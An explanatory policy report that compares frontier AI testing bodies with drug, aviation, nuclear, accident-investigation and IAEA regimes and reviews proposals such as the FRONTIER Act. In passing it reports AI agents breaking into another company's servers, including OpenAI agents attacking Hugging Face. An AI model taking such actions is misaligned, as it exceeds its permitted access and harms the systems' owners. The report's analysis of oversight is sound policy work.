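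A drug company now starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the results to the FDA and wait 30 days, according to the drug approval statute in the US Code (2020). The agency can block a trial, or stop one already under way, by issuing a clinical hold. It must give its reasons in writing and answer a request to lift the hold within 30 days.

The drug company, not the FDA, runs and pays for the trials, and the agency's staff analyse the data, according to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about CDER*. The company and the FDA can agree in writing on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing begins, the FDA can change that agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific issue about safety or effectiveness emerges. This protects the company from repeated demands for more studies.

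To win approval, a company needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug does what its label claims. It must also show that the drug is safe for that use, which in practice means that the benefits outweigh the known risks. The FDA must refuse a drug if it has "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe. The agency doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous, so gaps in the evidence count against the company. European officials face a harder test with AI, because they can order better safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

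The final review takes a median of eight months for urgent drugs and twelve for others, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The trials beforehand usually take years. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of the urgent ones and 68% of the rest in the first round of review.

A company pays the FDA $4.6 million to submit a drug application with clinical data in fiscal 2027, though the agency can waive the fee for a small business's first application (FDA, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*). The FDA reports that these fees and public money together supported 5,153 full-time posts in drug review in fiscal 2025, roughly fifty times the size of AISI's technical staff. Industry fees supply 49% of the FDA's whole budget, which gives critics a reason to doubt its independence. But a company owes the application fee when it applies, whether or not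 the FDA approves the drug.

After approval, the company needs permission again for major changes to how it makes the drug. The FDA received 1,667 such requests in fiscal 2025, and it aims to decide each within four months. It also received 1,787 submissions about smaller changes, which companies can make without waiting for its agreement.

### Why companies agree to recalls

The FDA can order a recall of food, medical devices, cosmetics and some biological products, but a recall of most drugs is formally voluntary. The exception is that the FDA can order a company to recall a controlled substance, such as an opioid, if the drug is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, according to the head of the agency's recalls branch in FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*. Even where the FDA can order a recall, it first lets the company act voluntarily, according to Mettler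 in *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America*.

Companies have strong reasons to agree. The FDA can warn the public itself, as it did when eye drops contaminated with drug-resistant bacteria caused blindness and deaths. It also put the manufacturer on an import alert to keep its products out of the country. The FDA can ask a court to seize stock or forbid further sales. It can withdraw a drug's approval after a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent danger to public health. A company that refuses also gives injured patients' lawyers useful evidence, and it will need the FDA's approval for its next drug.

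These threats are slower than an order would be. In January 2017 the FDA announced that the maker of Hyland's teething tablets, a homeopathic product for babies, had not agreed to a recall. The company recalled the tablets that April. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that Rosa DeLauro, a Democratic congresswoman, proposed giving the FDA power to order drug recalls because it would otherwise need "an arduous legal process" against such companies.

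A voluntary recall therefore differs from AISI's voluntary agreements, because a developer that ignores AISI's advice does not risk seizure, suspension or loss of approval. The White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, which came soon after the order against Fable 5, was closer to a recall request.

### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to run a commercial reactor without a licence, now issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant analyses how the plant would behave in accidents, such as a loss of cooling water. The NRC's engineers check that analysis, sometimes with their own computer models, and a separate committee of experts reviews the result. The applicant must give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The NRC bills the applicant by the hour for its review.

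Approval can take years. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build and run two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the NRC approved the application in February 2012. The first reactor entered commercial service in 2023, though construction caused most of the delay after 2012. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant, who can walk around, read records and talk to staff. It can also order a plant to shut down, as it did in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years. The company's operators had to carry out the order, just as Anthropic's engineers had to switch off Fable 5. But a reactor can't be moved to another state overnight, and an on-site inspector can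 see whether it is running.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from this system. It proposes that government agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and place independent examiners inside AI companies. The nuclear comparison works better for the examiners than for the hazard levels, because engineers can calculate fairly well how much radioactive material a plant could release, but nobody has a comparable formula for the harm a model could do.

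### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate, and each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer runs and pays for the tests, and FAA staff watch some of them. The FAA pays for its oversight with public money, much of it from taxes on air travel.

Many of the standards are precise. Everyone aboard a full airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. According to the FAA, a new type usually takes five to nine years to certify, and a modified type takes three to five. If a danger appears later, the agency can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

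The US Department of Transportation (2020) counted 4,173 FAA certificates for design modifications and 10,340 approvals for new parts between 2013 and 2017. The FAA couldn't do all this work alone, so it authorises some manufacturers to do part of the certification. At Boeing, a separate unit of employees represents the FAA. They know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but Boeing pays their salaries.

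### The Boeing 737 MAX

In January 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a modified version of an existing aircraft. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing first showed the FAA a fairly weak version of MCAS, then later let it act at lower speeds and move part of the tail about four times as far. Wings' *Why plane certification still needs to be fixed* points out that the system the FAA saw at the start was not the one that ended up in the aircraft. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known.

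Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the system.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to such a failure. It estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the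 MAX on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and acts only once each time they detect a problem, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. The agency also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing them in alternating weeks, an arrangement the FAA said would free its inspectors to watch the production line. The FAA has since let Boeing resume the job.

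Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. Manufacturers must now investigate any interference with employees who work on the FAA's behalf. The agency has also become more careful, and approved the smaller MAX 7 only on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) states that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. Quartz (2026) reported that Boeing had to update the flight-control software, the crew alerts and an engine anti-ice system.

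The FAA had the legal powers that AISI lacks. It could have refused the certificate, and it could have grounded the fleet after the first crash. It failed because its officials did not understand what they were approving, and the company had reasons not to explain it to them.

Unlike the FAA in 2017, an AI tester can run a model hundreds of times on tasks it designed itself, so it doesn't have to take the developer's word for what the model can do. But it still relies on the developer to tell it how staff use the model internally, which safeguards the public version will have, and whether the model has changed since the test. Requiring developers to report such changes, and penalizing them for hiding any, would address the problem that MCAS exposed.

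The same weakness could affect a proposal now popular in Washington. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the industry and the administration may settle on a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could hire people who know the models well. But unless the government kept enough experts of its own to check their work, the government would rely on the industry much as the FAA relied on Boeing.

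### What the three have that AI regulators lack

The FDA, the FAA and the NRC share four sources of power, and regulators of frontier models have each of them only in part.

| Source of power | Frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The law forbids sale or operation without approval | China clears public chatbots, mainly for political content. Western governments require no approval. |
| The applicant must prove its case | EU developers must assess their own models, but officials must show a breach before they can fine anyone. |
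| Inspectors have a right of entry | The EU can demand access to a model. British and American testers need the developer's consent. |
| There is a product or site to stop | Closed models run in data centres. Nobody can collect every copy of an open one. |

These regulators get most of their power from the legal ban on selling a product before they approve it. A drug company that stalls the FDA delays its own income, while an AI developer can stall a testing body and still launch on schedule. The ban also makes inspection easier to enforce. Under the US Code, FDA inspectors may enter a drug factory at any reasonable time after showing their credentials and a written notice, and refusing them access to required records is an offence in itself. The EU can punish an AI developer for a similar refusal, but the developer's model stays on the market in the meantime.

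A product's physical form matters most when something goes wrong, because each unit recovered can do no more harm. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect a poisonous medicine, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Deleting most copies of an open-weight model would not give the same protection, because people could replace them all from one surviving copy.

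### The case for approving models in advance

There were no rules about testing when Massengill tested only the flavour, appearance and fragrance of its medicine. American AI developers today also choose most of their own tests. An approval rule would let someone with no product to sell decide which dangers a developer must look for, and it would apply before anyone was hurt.

Requiring approval would also give developers a reason to help settle disputes over unclear evidence quickly. At present, a developer can release a model while officials are still arguing about a test result. *Certified Safe* adds that approval reduces the advantage a developer has from knowing far more about its model than the government does.

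Approving frontier models in advance could be manageable, since few companies can afford to train one. *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer would need permission before training began. During training, the regulator would list specific requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the results were good enough, the regulator would approve the model under stated conditions. Because this process starts before training, it would also cover models the developer meant to use only internally.

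A formal process would also protect developers from unexplained orders like the first one against Fable 5. A drug company can demand the FDA's reasons for a clinical hold. If the agency refuses to approve a drug or withdraws an approval, the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court.

Supporters can point to aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Certification deserves only part of the credit, because pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also make flying safer. The record worsened in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

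### The case against

A regulator needs to know what counts as passing. The FDA judges a drug for the use on its label, but a single frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers a proposal to make developers evaluate models before using them to build their successors, and asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough. He is cautious about new regulation and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. That approach works well for a medical chatbot, but it doesn't help much when an agent breaks into another company's servers during a test.

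The major obstacles listed in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Until such experiments exist, an AI law that copied the FDA's rule on insufficient information would keep every frontier model off the market.

Delay could do more harm with AI models than with medicines. If Mythos 5 had entered an eight-month review, the FDA's median for urgent drugs, on the day Anthropic released it in June 2026, approval would have come in February 2027. By then, anyone, including attackers, could have been using the comparable open model Kimi K3.1 Pro for about three months, while American security teams were still waiting for permission to use Mythos 5. Developers would release several generations of models during a review as long as the FAA's.

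Officials may also be too cautious. Victims and the press know to blame the regulator for approving a harmful product, but the people who would have benefited from a useful one seldom find out that it was held back. Economists have long made this complaint about the FDA, and it would also apply to a regulator that held back an AI model that could have helped a hospital repair its network.

Hinton put the cost of drug approval at around a billion dollars in an interview reported by IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). That probably overstates what AI developers would have to pay, since much of the money in drug development goes into trials on people. Automated cyber tests are cheap by comparison, and a testing body can use the same simulated network on many models. Studies of how much a model helps human volunteers would cost more.

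Even modest costs favour large companies, which may help write the standards and can afford to wait for approval while a start-up runs out of money. Fee waivers like the FDA's would help start-ups a little. Exempting models trained with less computing power would help more, but *Certified Safe* warns that a computing-power threshold may not separate dangerous models from safe ones.

### A shorter kind of approval

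The FDA's rule for starting human trials may suit frontier models better than its rule for selling drugs. A developer would submit its test results and could release the model after 30 days unless the regulator objected. The regulator could still halt the model later, but it would have to give written reasons and answer an appeal quickly. Thirty days is much less time than open models have recently needed to catch up on cyber tasks. Executive Order 14409 already allows for government access of that length, though it gives nobody the power to object.

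Major changes to a model would need a new submission and minor ones only a notice, as with changes to drug manufacturing. The same 30-day wait could apply before a developer gave an experimental model internet access, when the public first faces some risk from it.

The weakness of this approach is that a model is approved automatically if the regulator doesn't object in time. An agency with too few experts would let dangerous models through because it ran out of time, and Congress lengthened the 60-day limit in the 1938 drug law partly for that reason. A 30-day limit would work only if the regulator could start testing well before the 30 days began, with staff who understood the model without relying on the developer to explain it.

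## What do inspectors and investigators without sanctions achieve?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but regulators and companies eventually follow most of its advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, cannot itself punish a country that hides uranium. Both resemble AISI more than the FDA or the FAA does, because their main power is to investigate and report their findings. Unlike AISI, which has to ask for evidence, both have a legal right to it.

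### How the NTSB gets its evidence

After a serious accident, NTSB investigators may enter the site, take the wreckage, copy company records and question witnesses under oath. If a company refuses, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. The FAA requires airliners to carry flight data and cockpit voice recorders, so investigators don't have to rely on the airline's account.

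The investigators still need the companies' engineers, so the board makes the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA parties to the investigation. Their experts examine the wreckage alongside the board's staff. The board keeps out the parties' lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions alone.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone removed it. Boeing could find no record of the work on the panel, and two months later it had still not given the National Transportation Safety Board a full list of the 25 people on the team that handled such panels. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained about this to a Senate committee on 6 March, and Boeing supplied the list the same day. Nobody had fined the company, but it faced a possible subpoena and scrutiny from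 senators.

No investigator had comparable powers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

### Recommendations that others may refuse

The NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025 and issued 131 new safety recommendations, 14 of them urgent, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. It cannot order anyone to carry them out. But when it addresses a recommendation to the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the public can read the reply.

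For decades the NTSB has reported that recipients accept slightly more than 80% of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. In about 2019, ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* put the average above 80% across more than 14,900 recommendations. The yearly rates hardly change, so they are probably cumulative, which would hide a bad recent year.

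Some recipients do far worse than the average. A journalism centre found that the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). This figure and the average may not count the same things, but the gap is very large.

Even a successful recommendation can take years. In September 2022 a De Havilland Otter seaplane crashed off Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that part of the mechanism that adjusts the tail had unscrewed in flight. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page shows that the board closed three recommendations to the manufacturer in April 2026, after judging the company's response adequate.

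Railways took half a century to adopt one NTSB recommendation, for technology that stops a train automatically if its driver misses a signal. The NTSB began recommending it after two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. The railways objected to the cost, and the regulator did not require it. In September 2008 a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress made the technology compulsory the following month, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. By the board's count, it could have prevented about 150 accidents and 300 deaths in the meantime.

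A regulator can have good reasons to refuse a safety recommendation. Experts interviewed for InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* said that agencies have limited money and must judge whether a safety benefit justifies an often expensive change. An investigator who has spent a year on one crash doesn't have to make that comparison. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. Six months later, Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all 50 were necessary. She could publicly shame the agencies that had not acted but had no power to compel them.

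### Why investigators do not regulate

The NTSB opened in 1967 inside the Transportation Department. Congress made it fully independent from 1975, having concluded that an investigator could not do its work properly unless it was separate from every agency it might criticise. A regulator that investigates a crash may have to admit that it wrote a weak rule or approved a bad design. If the FAA had been the only American agency to investigate the 737 MAX crashes, it would have been judging its own decision to certify the plane.

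The separation can also make witnesses more candid, because the person questioning them can't revoke their licences. American law goes further and bars the board's reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use many of the underlying facts. AI developers have no such protection, and California has used OpenAI's own publications against it.

AISI and CAISSI don't regulate, but they lack the NTSB's independence. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and issued the order against Fable 5. Staff at the centre who thought the order rested on weak evidence would have to contradict their own secretary to say so. AISI's parent department also works to attract AI investment to Britain.

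### How the IAEA keeps track of uranium

The IAEA's right to inspect comes from agreements with states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. But a country can stay outside the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan have, or leave it with three months' notice.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material and seal its containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them. Cameras in tamper-evident cases record storage rooms and processing areas between visits. If the seals are intact and the pictures show no unexplained movement, the inspectors can be fairly sure the material is still there without measuring everything again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. The seals and cameras can't stop anyone from taking the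 material, and they work only while the state leaves them in place. In June 2022 Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras.

AISI cannot be sure that a model is still the one it tested, because the developer can change it after the test without telling the institute. Chips that sign a record of what they run might one day reveal such changes, as a seal reveals tampering.

If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

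North Korea's case shows what inspectors can achieve through detection alone. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratory analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two sites where they expected to find nuclear waste, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The agency had exposed the false declaration more than ten years before the test, which gave other governments time to negotiate, but it had no power over how they used that time.

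### Iran closes the door

Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. That could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, and by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks.

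Inspectors could still visit the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the attacks, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. The agency now "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

At the Security Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access and said Iran was legally obliged to grant it (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the IAEA board in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks.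 Iran also worried that the agency's information might leak, and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China dispute their validity. The sanctions have not restored inspectors' access to the bombed sites. Sanctions therefore don't guarantee access when a government thinks inspection is more dangerous than punishment. The dispute over confidentiality has a parallel in AI, since a developer that fears leaks of its weights or methods has a reason to limit testers' access.

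### Four conditions for influence

The NTSB's record suggests that a body without sanctions has the most influence when it has guaranteed access to evidence and freedom to publish, when a regulator must respond to it, and when one company's accident hurts the whole industry. The IAEA, AISI and CAISI have these advantages only in part.

| Condition | NTSB | IAEA | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
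| Guaranteed access to evidence | Yes, backed by courts | By treaty, but states can obstruct it | No | No |
| Freedom to publish | Yes | Partly; many reports are confidential | Mostly | Officials can pause its reports |
| An authority that must answer | Transportation secretary, within 90 days | No deadline for the Security Council | None | None |
| Harm shared across the industry | Strong in aviation | Strong in nuclear power | Uncertain in AI | Uncertain in AI |

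AISI is fairly free to publish, but a developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. CAISSI is less free, as the pause in its public reports in June showed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators inside companies to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. It also rules out company ownership and any payment that depends on the findings. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISSI, so they should easily meet those last two conditions.

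No regulator, minister or developer has to reply to either institute's findings. A duty to reply would at least put any refusal and its reasons on record, but a ninety-day deadline would be too slow for a launch ten days away.

Inspectors without legal powers can influence companies when an accident at one would harm them all, as nuclear power shows. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants feared that another accident at any plant could close them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants but has no legal powers. The regulator later shut the Peach Bottom plant because staff had slept on duty. In January 1988, while the plant was still closed, the institute sent a scathing assessment to the directors of the company that ran it. The company's chairman and president soon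 left, partly because of pressure from the other companies.

AI developers have some reason to feel the same way. Campaign groups sued five of them together in November, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories welcomed calls for embedded outside evaluators, linking to posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But an AI developer can gain from a rival's accident by presenting itself as the safer choice, much as Anthropic did when OpenAI paused some training in August. Developers of open-weight models may feel even less pressure, because they may never learn who used a copy of their model in an attack.

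### The institutes' international network

AISI and CAISSI belong to a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator (UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025)). China is not a member, and the AI Security Institute lists ten that are: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

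The network's main task is to improve and align testing methods. Its guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), covers how to define the aim of an evaluation and choose suitable tests. Members have also run three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is open-weight, so the testers needed nobody's permission. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third examined AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

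The AI Security Institute does not name the United States as a participant in the third test. The United States remains active in the network, and hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluation. NIST (2026) wrote that its centre would use such discussions to advocate for American interests and "gold-standard measurement science".

Common methods make findings harder to dismiss. If two institutes score the same model differently, they can work out whether the model or their method caused the difference, and a developer can't simply quote the more favorable result. But the network gives its members no right to demand a model from a company or a test result from each other. Membership did not stop the White House from asking American developers to withhold new models from AISI in September 2026.

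### The Paris Call

That same month, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross dangerous thresholds. The list of signatories published on 21 September included no American, Chinese or British leader. Inspectors gained no new rights, because the signatories were only making requests.

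On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a more detailed declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The governments were probably added because the declaration was still open to new signatures. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,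 took part in the talks.

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which come before most release tests. Governments and companies agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents.

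The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company can therefore decide that a test isn't appropriate, and no evaluator can require one. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the urgent priorities but don't specify who may verify what, and the Canadian version omits the word. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc.

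The declaration could still have some effect. A developer that signed and then refused a reasonable test would have to explain itself to nine governments, and common formats would make it easier to compare models. But AISI already had voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the declaration adds little to its access. Google DeepMind also has an agreement with AISI, which suggests that refusing to sign is weak evidence that a company is unwilling to be tested.

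### A global framework within a year

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked countries to develop it within a year and to include credible, independent oversight. He wanted countries to be more open about near misses as well as serious incidents, so that others could learn from them as airlines learn from an NTSB report. He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

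His proposal does not yet include a right of inspection. A testing regime could eventually include one, but states would have to agree on who may inspect, what developers must show inspectors and what happens if a developer refuses. A year is very little time to agree on all this, especially when the United States says it opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns of an AI arms race and suggests that trusted, confidential ways to check claims about frontier models could reduce tension. This gives governments a selfish reason to agree to such checks, since a government that can verify a rival's restraint has less cause to assume the worst.

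An AI inspectorate would need the consent of the countries where most frontier models are made, above all the United States and China. The IAEA could begin without that kind of consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers from full inspections, and the agency does most of its work elsewhere. An AI agency with the same exemption would miss most of the models it was created to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, because each wanted proof that the other was destroying its weapons. AI models would be harder to inspect than missiles, which could be counted, because a model's weights can be copied to another building in minutes.

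## What would make a test result binding?

No British or American law blocks the release of a frontier model for doing badly in a safety test. Several proposals would bring the two countries closer to such a rule, each by fixing a different part of the process.

| Proposal | Step it would repair | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A British regulator for frontier models | Access, decision and order | A research group's recommendation. No bill. |
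| The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress | Access, finding and order | Introduced in July, not passed |
| Government-funded research centres as assessors | Finding | A think tank's recommendation |
| Capability thresholds set in law | Decision | Proposed in Congress. Companies set their own. |
| Compulsory safety cases | Finding and decision | No British or American law requires them |

None of these proposals gives officials control over the machines, so the developer's engineers would still have to carry out any order.

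### Britain's promised law

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it has not yet introduced a bill. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and pointed out that AISI already had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In August he still defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His argument looked weaker after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI early access.

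Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for an AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

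Andy Burnham's announcement of 30 November did not settle what would make a test result binding. The prime minister wants independent experts to check developers' work, and told MPs that they might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's (2026) *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But the only bill the Prime Minister's Office named that day concerns the cyber defences of essential services. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

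The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, made a more specific proposal on 13 July. It wants a dedicated regulator that can compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms come to light, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a regulator could have demanded access to Mythos 5.1. It could also turn a test finding into a release condition, for instance that only vetted security firms may use a model until its safeguards improve. The power to intervene later would let it act on harms that testing missed.

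Ministers would have to define what a developer must hand over for testing. A model that can only answer questions may be far less dangerous than the same model with internet access, passwords and permission to run programs. A law that covered only the model itself could leave the more dangerous product untested.

Parliament would also have to decide who judges the risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. It recommended a package of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so ministers should have to state a position by about mid-January.

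### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Three Democrats and three Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan (2026), *FRONTIER Act*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the AI bills that cleared a committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

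The bill would put a new under secretary at the Commerce Department in charge of oversight. Under the existing executive order, the head of the NSA decides which models the voluntary testing framework covers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

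The strictest duties in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator with a government licence. The verifier can demand records, systems and interviews with staff, and its work covers models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the government sees it.

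A developer then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the verifier has seven days to say whether the planned fixes are enough. But the developer doesn't need the verifier's approval to release a model. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, though the Commerce Department could require some corrections by regulation.

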